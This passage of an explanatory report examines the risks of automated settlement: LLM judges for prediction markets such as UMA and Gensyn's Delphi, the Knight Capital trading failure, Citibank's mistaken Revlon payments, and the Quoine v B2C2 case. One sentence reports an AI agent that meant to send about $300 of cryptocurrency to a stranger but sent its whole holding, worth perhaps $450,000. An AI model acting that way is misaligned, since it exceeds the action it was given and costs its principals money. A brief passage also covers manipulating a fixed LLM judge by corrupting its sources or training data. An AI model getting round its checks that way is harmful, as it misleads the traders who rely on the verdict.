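A year earlier, Chainlink researchers Vass, Ward and Zintus-art had reported a higher overall score in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (2025). They had GPT-4o judge 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Their system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected whole web pages and extracted an answer from them. It was right on 89.3% of the outcomes overall. Its accuracy was 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics, so errors were about 50 times as common in politics as in sports.

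The system did worst on questions about time, such as how often Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin in a month or which of two announcements came first. Journalists rarely report such details because few readers want them. Vass and colleagues found that rewriting the questions with explicit dates improved the results.

The test included only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which probably made the task easier because the press covers popular events well. Kota adds that the test didn't exclude events GPT-4o might have seen in training. Even under these conditions, the system got about 178 markets wrong.

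Vass and colleagues also doubted that agreement between models is enough, because models increasingly learn from the same data and may share biases. Chainlink's corporate actions pilot relied on such agreement, but Kota's error correlations suggest that the doubt was justified.

UMA tested a model called Truth Bot as a proposer of answers. It was right 75% of the time, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, though many of its errors came from answering before the question's deadline. On sports and asset prices it was right 99.3% of the time, helped by querying data services directly for the prices. UMA ran the bot alongside human proposers and published its answers on X without submitting them to the blockchain, so its errors didn't move any money.

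These averages include many easy questions. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on only the hard ones, using 259 Polymarket questions where somebody had formally challenged the proposed answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final decision in 89.58% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%. Two versions of GPT-4o matched it in 78.38% and 71.43%.

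The study counts a model as correct when it agrees with UMA, but UMA's answer may itself be wrong. One disputed market, with more than $200 million in trading, was about whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. UMA's final answer was "No". A model that answered "Yes" would be marked wrong, although many traders would have agreed with it. The researchers also relied on a prompt to keep the models from using information that appeared after UMA's decision, but a model with web search may not always have followed it.

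Wen and colleagues asked each model every question three times. The version of GPT-4o built for search gave the same answer all three times on 86% of the questions, while the ordinary version did so on 64%. Yet the search version agreed with UMA less often than the ordinary version did. Repeating a question therefore measures how consistent a model is, and a consistent model can still be wrong.

If people knew in advance which contracts would end in a dispute, they could handle those from the start. The same researchers gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had been disputed, and asked them to identify which ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 57% and GPT-4o scored 40%, while guessing would give 50%. Disputes seem to arise mostly from events and conflicting reports after the contract opens, so a warning based on wording alone would miss many of them.

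Newer systems do better, at least on clear questions. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used research agents (models that search the web over many steps) to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. An agent that can keep searching would probably have found that Glen Powell hosted the show. But the agents wrote these questions to be easy to verify, and about 96% were unambiguous, whereas traders in real markets often argue about what a contract means. A 5% error rate would also mean 500 wrong settlements per 10,000. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the strongest models from late 2026, which may well do better.

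### Markets that already pay on a model's verdict

Gensyn, a company that builds blockchain infrastructure for AI, runs a market called Delphi in which a model decides the outcome. The Block reported in *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) that Delphi launched in April 2026 and that only invited users could create markets at first. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says the market now runs on the company's main network.

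The person who creates a Delphi market chooses the model from a list and writes the prompt used to settle the question. The creator also keeps a position in the market and, according to The Block, earns 1.5% of the trading volume once it settles. On $100,000 of trading, the fee is $1,500. The creator's position could be worth more than that, and it gives the creator a financial interest in how the model settles the question.

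Gensyn's main safeguard is that other people can check the judge's work. Creators can pick an open model that runs in a controlled environment and produces a receipt, and anyone can then rerun it to confirm that it gives the same answer. But in the test version of Delphi, the creator collected the evidence by hand, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*. Gensyn's *Settling a Market* adds that the creator then put the evidence in the prompt, ran the model and selected the outcome its answer indicated. A rerun proves that the model gave this answer to this text, but not that the text was accurate or complete, so in a case like Glen Powell's every rerun would repeat the same mistake.

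Creators can also choose a commercial model, which is faster. Nobody can guarantee that rerunning such a model will give the same result, because it runs on another company's computers and may answer differently each time. According to The Block, Gensyn's chief executive said that the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once the creator has chosen it. This claim is easier to believe of an open model than of one that another company controls.

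Gensyn acknowledges that its judge can be wrong, but argues that people can trace a bad verdict to a specific prompt, model and run. That is an advantage over a closed committee, though it helps traders less once they have lost money, since Gensyn says it cannot rewrite a market after launch.

Kalshi uses a model earlier in the process. The Paypers reports that Kalshi's staff check the wording of contracts with an agent called Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. If Harrison misses an ambiguity, a person still decides the outcome.

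### Fixing the judge in advance

Delphi resembles a proposal in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford. Hall works with the research lab of the article's publisher, a16z crypto, an investment firm that also backs Gensyn. Under the proposal, the contract's creator records the exact model version, the prompt and the permitted sources on a blockchain before trading starts. When the contract ends, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

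The main gain is transparency. Traders can see how the contract will settle before they risk any money, and nobody can change the rules afterwards. The choice of judge can matter a lot. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two models systematically reached different answers on the same case file. A fixed model also has no bets of its own, whereas holders of UMA's token can vote on contracts they have a stake in.

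But fixing the judge doesn't improve a badly written contract. Hall cites a market on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, which was settled according to a federal agency's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its site until the next day, and traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A model that followed the contract would have made the same decision.

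Some contracts may also need an answer other than yes or no. The law firm Steptoe describes a bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at an event where she appeared on stage but didn't audibly sing. Polymarket counted this as a performance. Kalshi found its own rules unclear and settled at the last traded price, so neither side received the full payout. A frozen language model judge could do this only if its prompt included that option.

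A frozen judge also cannot improve. A contract that named GPT-4o in early 2025 would still depend on it today, even though better models are available. The company that runs a model may withdraw it before the contract ends.

a16z crypto answers the problem of errors by arguing that a model needs to be predictable more than it needs to be perfect, because traders can allow for its known weaknesses. That protects traders who know the model well, but it makes the market's prices less useful to everyone else. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the judge is known to miss one in five events of this kind. A "Yes" contract is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 or 72 cents, and a reader who takes the price as a probability will be badly misled. Hall criticises existing markets for this same mixture of forecasting the event and forecasting the judge.

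Predictability also creates a security problem, because anyone who wants to influence the verdict has months to study the model and the prompt if both are known that far ahead. Hall replies that nobody can edit a fixed model, so an attacker would have to corrupt its sources or tamper with its training data long before the contract existed. He considers both harder and less certain to work than bribing a committee member, and he recommends prompts that draw on many independent sources.

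This reply is convincing for an election that hundreds of newsrooms cover. It is weaker for an obscure event with only one or two small sources, as Hall partly concedes. Gensyn built Delphi for such niche markets. Hall suggests starting with contracts where little money is at stake, which would limit losses while operators learn how the judges fail.

Another option is to keep the judge's identity uncertain. Wolters Kluwer points to ancient Athens, where large, randomly chosen juries were harder to manipulate than any single judge. A contract could name ten models in advance and draw three at random when it ends. Traders would still know the rules, but they couldn't prepare for one judge. The draw would help less if the ten models shared weaknesses, and in Kota's test even models from three different companies were often wrong together.

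## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trades

Software that sends out orders can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it. This happened on 1 August 2012 to the American stockbroker Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million. No language model was involved. The fullest public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

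### Old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open on 1 August a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part.

Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that came with an order. "Yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code.

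Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the router once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The move left the code unable to stop when an order was filled, but this did no harm for seven years because nobody used Power Peg.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which left Power Peg on it. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

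On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still used the flag's old meaning and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

### From 212 orders to 397 million shares

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 1.9 million shares per customer order. But the average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on trade size would have stopped very little.

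Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it hadn't meant to buy. In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own. US rules require a firm to make sure it can borrow shares before selling them short, and Knight hadn't done so.

The trades also moved prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half of the trading. A broker that pushes a price up by buying will probably get less when it sells, which may explain much of the loss. The $460 million loss was about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion in positions.

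Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming customer orders still carried the flag, so more of them now set it off. The team may have thought the removal was cautious, since undoing the latest change is a common response to a software failure. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading even if nobody yet knew the cause.

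### Ninety-seven emails

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send automated emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened.

Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by building the messages into its monitoring.

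That is probably right, but reading one email might not have been enough. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so a reader could have taken "Power Peg disabled" to mean that everything was as it should be. To see the danger, the reader had to ask why an order in 2012 involved Power Peg at all.

The emails also went to a group, and no one in particular was responsible for answering them. A system that reads documents with language models can have the same weakness if it escalates doubtful items to a shared inbox. Chainlink's software flagged Vodafone's dividend for manual review when its models disagreed, but a flag like that protects the banks only if the record is held until someone reviews it. Knight's system sent its orders without waiting for a review. A safer design would have held every order for the new programme until a named person cleared the error. If that person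 had been away, some customers would have traded late, which is a much smaller problem than 45 minutes of unintended trades.

### What the market access rule required

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, which it published in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system (a venue that matches buyers and sellers outside the exchanges), as well as brokers that let customers trade through their connection.

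These brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset limit on total credit or capital. The same standard applies to blocking erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders that break a price or size limit, alone or combined with others over a short period. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

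Knight's staff had assessed the firm in 2011 and decided that it complied. They mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he didn't notice.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

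### Controls that could have worked within seconds

Knight had some automatic checks, but they were in the wrong places. Several screened orders before they reached the router, when nothing was wrong yet with the 212 orders. Another kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price, but it didn't apply to these orders because customers had sent them before the opening for the day's first auction.

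The SEC found that Knight lacked a control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer had ordered 500 shares and each trade was for 100, the sixth trade would have exceeded the order. On average, each of the 212 orders produced about seven trades a second, so this check could have stopped the router in under a second. It would have to run separately from the router's code, because Knight had accidentally disabled the Power Peg counter that once did the same job inside the router.

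A capital limit would have taken longer to stop the trading than a check that matches trades to customers' orders, but it works even when nobody can do that matching. The unwanted positions built up in a single account that had a $2 million limit, counting long and short positions together. At the average pace of about $2.5 million a second, they passed the limit within the first second. Trading continued because Knight hadn't linked the account to any automatic control, although it already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

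A limit for the whole firm would have to be much higher than $2 million. If Knight's limit had allowed another $200 million of positions, it would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, and a 7% loss on those positions would have been $14 million. The limit would also have to add long and short positions together, because subtracting one from the other leaves only $350 million, about 5% of what Knight had at risk.

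WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to other brokers, mentions controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Such a halt stops good orders along with bad ones, so staff may hesitate to use it unless the firm has decided beforehand when they should.

### Checks that depended on people

A second technician could have compared the eight servers in the days before 1 August. The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring this "simple double-check" could have prevented the event, whereas a capital limit would only have reduced the loss. But second reviewers also miss errors, and several people approved Citibank's mistaken payments before they went out. Software could do this check more reliably by hashing the code on each server and keeping the router switched off unless all eight hashes matched.

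Once the market opened, Knight relied on staff to monitor its positions on a screen. The monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions but not their limits, so staff had to know the limits already. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff immediately saw large positions building up, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account also held trades from other sources.

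People noticed the problem almost at once, but the router kept trading for about 45 minutes. Even if they had disconnected it after five minutes, Knight would already have had roughly $740 million in unwanted positions.

### The rule since 2012

The main requirements of Rule 15c3-5 are the same today. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) offers staff guidance, which isn't a rule.

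In June 2026, the SEC proposed a narrow amendment to Rule 15c3-5 in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). The main proposal would scrap a requirement that trading venues try to avoid filling orders at worse prices than other venues display. Brokers are exempt from most of Rule 15c3-5 when they route orders for exchanges to meet this requirement. The amendment would remove that exemption, since it would no longer have a purpose. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) calls this a "conforming" change. Comments closed on 17 August, and the SEC doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026.

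FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, found some firms still setting unreasonable capital and credit thresholds. The level of a limit matters as much as the software that enforces it, because a $10 billion limit on new positions would not have stopped any of Knight's trades.

The rule also covers only access to trading venues. A custodian that credits shares to clients after a stock split isn't sending an order to an exchange, so Rule 15c3-5 doesn't require a capital limit or duplicate check at that step.

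### Why a misread document is harder to stop

Knight's losses are strong evidence for automatic limits on software that can repeat an error quickly. They are weaker evidence about language models misreading documents, partly because Knight's fault was deterministic. The eighth server would have failed the same way every time an order with the flag reached it during trading hours, so a single realistic test could have exposed the fault. A language model might read 100 split announcements correctly and then misread the next because of an unusual sentence. Testing can estimate how often this happens, but it can't show whether the model will read a particular document correctly.

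Knight's fault was also in how it carried out orders that were correct. A computer could have caught the error by comparing the number of shares traded with the number the customer ordered. When a language model misreads an announcement, the payment instruction itself is wrong, so comparing the payment with the instruction would not reveal the mistake.

Volume limits help even less. If a bank credits 3,000 shares instead of 4,000 after the four-for-one split, it sends a single instruction for too few shares, so any limit low enough to block the error would also block the correct credit. A single wrong value can be expensive in fast-moving markets, as when automated updates liquidated sound loans at the blockchain lending services Aave and Moonwell.

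Limits are still useful when a misreading causes many payments or an unusually large one. A bank could cap the total value that unreviewed records can move in a day, to limit its loss even if nobody understood the error. A duplicate check would also help if software applied a correct split twice.

An earlier accident at Knight more closely resembles the problem of a bad source document. In October 2011 the firm ran a weekend disaster recovery test using test data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks kept using that data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised these fixes as too narrow, because Knight still had no general way to test whether its systems were using stale data. Stopping after one trade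 limits the damage from a stream of bad quotes, but a misread dividend may produce only one payment, so the bank has to catch the error before that payment goes out.

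## Citibank's mistaken payments and the limits of a second signature

Banks try to prevent mistaken payments by having a second or third person approve each payment. On 11 August 2020, three people approved a Citibank transaction that sent about $894 million to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. None of them realised that the money would leave the bank. The fullest account is *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), the ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit on whether the lenders had to return the money. It takes most of its facts from the trial judge's findings.

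### One field out of three

Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016, and Citibank acted as the lenders' agent, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on. In August 2020, five of the lenders were swapping their part of this loan for part of a newer one, and Revlon owed them interest up to the date of the swap. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay all the other lenders their interest as well. It sent Citibank $7.8 million to cover the interest for all the lenders.

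Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, made this difficult. The easiest way, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Flexcube would then pay every lender's interest, while staff directed the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. Staff could then rebuild the loan without the five departing lenders.

By default, Flexcube sent any payment out of the bank by wire. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, according to Citibank's manual. The employee who set up the transaction filled in only PRINCIPAL, a natural guess given the name. Flexcube therefore used Citibank's own money to wire 315 noteholders the whole principal of Revlon's loan, which wasn't due for another three years.

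### What the reviewers could see

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. A "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" verified it and an "approver" gave final consent. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three thought setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

The maker told the checker by email that the principal was going to the wash account, and the checker told the approver the same. The approver wrote back, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." The next day he told technical support that the screens had shown the wash account and the right boxes ticked for the principal. He had compared the entry with his own idea of a correct one, and it matched.

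When the checker released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning didn't show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. It was consistent with the $7.8 million of interest the checker expected to go out, so he clicked "YES". A warning that $901.7 million was about to leave would have been much harder to dismiss.

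Screenshots that the maker sent to the checker at 6:53 p.m., after the payment, did list $894 million of principal under "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing wrong because he assumed Flexcube had "paid" the money to the wash account.

Adding reviewers does little against an error of this kind. Suppose each reviewer independently overlooks 10% of errors. Three in a row would miss 0.1³, or one error in 1,000. Now suppose 2% of errors come from a belief all the reviewers share, so none of them can catch those. Three reviewers then miss 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as many. A fourth reviewer with the same belief would lower this only to about 2.0%. Similarly, the three models in Kota's prediction market test often failed on the same questions.

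A reviewer who had opened the manual could have caught the mistake. A program that compared the payments to the lenders with the money received from Revlon could also have caught it, because the payments were more than 100 times as large. Knight Capital also lacked this kind of control when its router traded far more shares than customers had ordered.

### The checker finds the error

At about 9 a.m. the next day, the checker began a routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits. He quickly found large discrepancies and realised that the principal had gone to the lenders. He was no more expert than when he had approved the payment some 15 hours earlier, but he was now looking at where the money had gone, which he could check without understanding the three fields.

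Citibank staff spent the next morning blaming the software. The approver warned his team that Flexcube was "not working properly", and learned only later that day that two fields had been left empty. Citibank began sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m., roughly 20 hours after the wires went out.

Managers for about 200 of the lenders returned some $385 million. Ten managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused to return it. They had a strong incentive to refuse, because the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Their clients had held debt with a market value of perhaps $100 million to $150 million and now had $500 million in cash.

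### The 2021 ruling for the lenders

Under New York law, someone who receives money by mistake normally has to return it, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. The lenders invoked an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if it did nothing to mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake.

New York's highest court had adopted this exception in *Banque Worms* in 1991. A company told its bank to repay a loan of nearly $2 million, then changed its mind, but the bank sent the money anyway. The court let the lender keep the money. It reasoned that wire transfers are useful partly because they are final, and that a creditor who receives money it is owed shouldn't have to wonder whether it will have to give the money back.

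In February 2021 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, applied the same rule to Revlon's lenders. Each had received exactly what Revlon owed it. Furman thought it reasonable to read such a payment as a deliberate repayment, and improbable that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had sent nearly $1 billion by accident.

The payments matched the lenders' balances exactly because the error made Flexcube process a full repayment, and it calculated each balance correctly. Software that applies one wrong value consistently can produce figures that look more deliberate than a typing error would, which may make a recipient less likely to suspect a mistake.

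### The reversal in 2022

The Second Circuit overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022, partly because the lenders had notice of the mistake. Under New York law, people have notice if they know facts that would lead a prudent person to ask questions whose answers would reveal the truth, regardless of what they actually believe. The mistake must appear to be more than a bare possibility, but it doesn't have to look likely.

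The court found four such facts. Revlon had to give Citibank three business days' notice of an early repayment, and Citibank had to pass this on promptly, but the lenders had received no notice. Revlon appeared to be insolvent, by as much as $1.71 billion according to a complaint that most of these managers had authorised before the payment arrived. It could have bought back much of the loan at a fraction of its face value. Four days before the payment, it had made investors an offer designed to keep the loan from falling due early, which made no sense if it was about to repay the loan.

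Four of the ten managers learned of the principal payment before they received Citibank's recall notices. An employee at one of the four asked colleagues whether it could be a mistake, though she later testified that she meant a mistake in the report of the payment. None of the ten called Citibank or Revlon. The court observed that the managers had nothing to gain by asking, so it judged them by what a prudent person would have done if a call could have prevented a loss.

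The other reason was that the loan wasn't due until 2023. The court read *Banque Worms* as protecting only creditors who are entitled to the money when they receive it. If Citibank had made the same error on the day the loan fell due, this argument would have failed, a full repayment would have looked much less suspicious, and the lenders might well have kept the $500 million.

### Twenty-eight months to get the money back

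Even after the appeal, Citibank had to negotiate the return of the money, and it reached agreement with all ten managers in December 2022. By then it had recovered about three quarters of the mistaken payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022). Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory* reported that the judge dismissed the case the following Monday but gave the parties 60 days to reopen it if the settlement fell through.

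Citibank could still recover the money largely because a court had frozen it. The bank sued the first manager six days after the payment, and the trial court quickly barred all ten from moving the funds. After losing in 2021, the bank asked to keep the freeze in place. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, it feared that even if it won the appeal, it might struggle to recover money the managers had already distributed to their clients. Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, so the bank could hardly count on the borrower to cover the loss.

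Citibank also knew who had the money, and the recipients were investment firms under the jurisdiction of a New York court. If a program sends tokens to an anonymous blockchain address, the owner of the address may transfer them elsewhere before anyone can identify whom to sue.

After the 2021 ruling, lenders and agents added "erroneous payment" clauses, nicknamed "Revlon Blockers", to standard loan agreements to avoid the same result, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins. Such a clause binds only those who sign it, so a custodian that wants the same protection when it credits too many shares after a stock split needs a similar term in its client agreements.

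Better payment notices would be another response. Citibank had sent each lender a notice that mentioned only interest, and one fund administrator was surprised that it omitted the principal. Furman found that banks generally had weak controls on such notices, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2021), and he suggested that they adopt a standard form. If a clear notice lists $78,000 and $9 million arrives, the recipient has a reason to suspect an error. But this works only if the notice and the payment come from separate processes. If both come from one golden record, they will match even when the figure is wrong, which could help the recipient argue that nothing looked wrong.

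### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup, Citibank's parent, made a much larger error in April 2024 but lost no money. It credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day. Fortune (2025) reports that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and that the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

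No funds left Citi, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). The bank reported the incident to the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency as a "near miss", according to CNBC's *Another ‘near miss’*. These reports aren't independent, since they all draw on a *Financial Times* article of 28 February 2025, which relied on an internal account and two people familiar with the event. But Citi has acknowledged the error and said there was "no impact to the bank or our client", in a statement quoted in Lake's *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (2025).

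As with Revlon, the people who approved the transaction missed the error, and someone checking balances found it. A check after posting was enough in 2024 because the money existed only as an entry in Citi's own books, and the bank could delete that entry without asking anyone until the customer moved the money. In the Revlon case, the same kind of check found the error after the money had reached other institutions.

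The size of the credit also helped, because no bank could overlook an extra $81 trillion in its balances for long. Citi said that a payment so large wouldn't have gone through anyway, according to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*. That is credible, but the system still accepted the entry, which a simple plausibility check could have rejected without human help. If the employee had typed $28,000, the balances would have looked normal, and the customer could have spent the money that morning.

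This was not an isolated event. *Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025) reports that Citi had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024. The count excludes smaller errors, which are harder to spot and probably more common.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

Citibank's lawyers could ask what people believed when the money arrived. But in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020, programs made the contracts on both sides while nobody was watching.

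Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own trading program placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. By 19 April so few offers were left that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two traders as possibly unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It then automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

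The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software normally based its offers on other orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. In 13 trades, the two traders paid about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which were worth roughly 12 bitcoin. The exchange settled the trades at once, even though this left the traders with negative bitcoin balances. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account.

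B2C2 sued and won. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". A risk statement on Quoine's website said that it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this wasn't part of the contract because Quoine hadn't given its users sufficient notice of it. Quoine could easily reverse the trades on its own system, but it had no right to. Citibank, by contrast, had a right to recover its mistaken payments to Revlon's lenders but couldn't easily reverse them.

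### Whose mistake counts

Quoine's main defence was that the trades were void because the two traders had made a mistake. In Singapore, a party can escape a contract on this ground if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew of the mistake. If the other party only ought to have known, that party must also have behaved unconscionably.

But neither side knew the trades were happening. Both sides' programs were deterministic, so four of the five judges reasoned that they could trace the programs' behaviour back to what people had programmed them to do. They asked whether B2C2's programmer, its director Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only somebody acting by mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that.

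The majority concluded that Boonen didn't. He had added the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions, and had twice lowered it. The majority also held that the traders were mistaken in assuming that Quoine's exchange would work properly, but not about the terms of the trades.

The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made. If Boonen had learned before the trades that the exchange was malfunctioning and had left his software running to take advantage of it, that would have counted against him. He emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning, after the trades were complete.

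The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought this email should have decided the case. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, which was plainly that something had broken. In his view computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them don't accept every absurd result in advance. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because B2C2 still had the bitcoin and nobody else had relied on the trades. He accepted that a court might have to refuse if B2C2's software had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

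Mance's approach seems fairer in this case, but the majority's gives traders more certainty. His test also works best when the error is enormous. A price 250 times too high is obviously wrong, but a custodian's client who receives 3,000 shares instead of 4,000 may not notice anything odd.

### Applying the cases to a language model

The majority's method is hard to apply to a language model because an engineer who asks a model to read announcements doesn't know how it will interpret the next one, whereas an engineer who writes a fallback price knows what that price is. The company that trained the model knows even less about how a bank will use it. A court could look at what the engineer knew of the model's error rate, or at whether staff kept it running after warnings. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop on this point, particularly for artificial intelligence that might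 be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the program reached its result.

The model's role also matters. In *Quoine* the programs made the contracts, but when a model misreads a stock split, the company has already set what its shareholders are due and the bank only carries out that decision incorrectly. A New York court would probably treat the overpayment as a mistaken payment, which the client must normally return. A client who is owed a $4,000 dividend and receives $400,000 isn't a creditor for the difference, so the discharge-for-value defense shouldn't allow the client to keep it.

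The bank's position is weaker when the recipient is owed the money. Suppose a $10 million bond falls due, and the issuer privately tells its paying agent to hold the payment. A model misreads the message as approval, and the agent pays out of its own funds. The bondholders get the right amount on the right day and have no reason to ask questions. These facts are close to those of *Banque Worms*, and the bondholders could probably keep the money.

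Pierre Leval, one of the appeal judges in the Revlon case, drew a distinction that would make an agent's mistaken payments harder to recover. Writing only for himself, he doubted that discharge for value covers pure accidents, since Citibank never meant to repay the loan. But when an agent misreads a message and pays, the payment is deliberate and the mistake is about whether the money is owed, which is the situation the exception describes.

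In a prediction market such as Gensyn's Delphi, a trader who loses because the model wrongly answers "No" will struggle to argue that this was a mistake about the terms, because the traders agreed that the model's answer would determine payment. Under the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, the result would probably stand unless the contract gave someone the right to correct it. An operator that wants this right has to include it in the terms that traders accept, and the program has to hold the money long enough for the operator to use it.

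## Payouts in the wrong unit or amount

Citi's mistaken $81 trillion credit did no harm because the bank deleted it before the customer used it. At each of two South Korean firms, an employee made a similar error by entering the right number in the wrong unit, and recipients sold part of what they had wrongly received before the firm could stop them. An AI agent bought about $300 of a cryptocurrency to give to a stranger, but then sent its entire holding, worth perhaps $450,000.

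### Samsung Securities: shares instead of won

On 6 April 2018, the broker Samsung Securities was due to pay a dividend of 1,000 won (a little under a dollar) per share to employees who held shares through its staff ownership plan. The employee who processed the payment instead entered 1,000 shares for each share they held.

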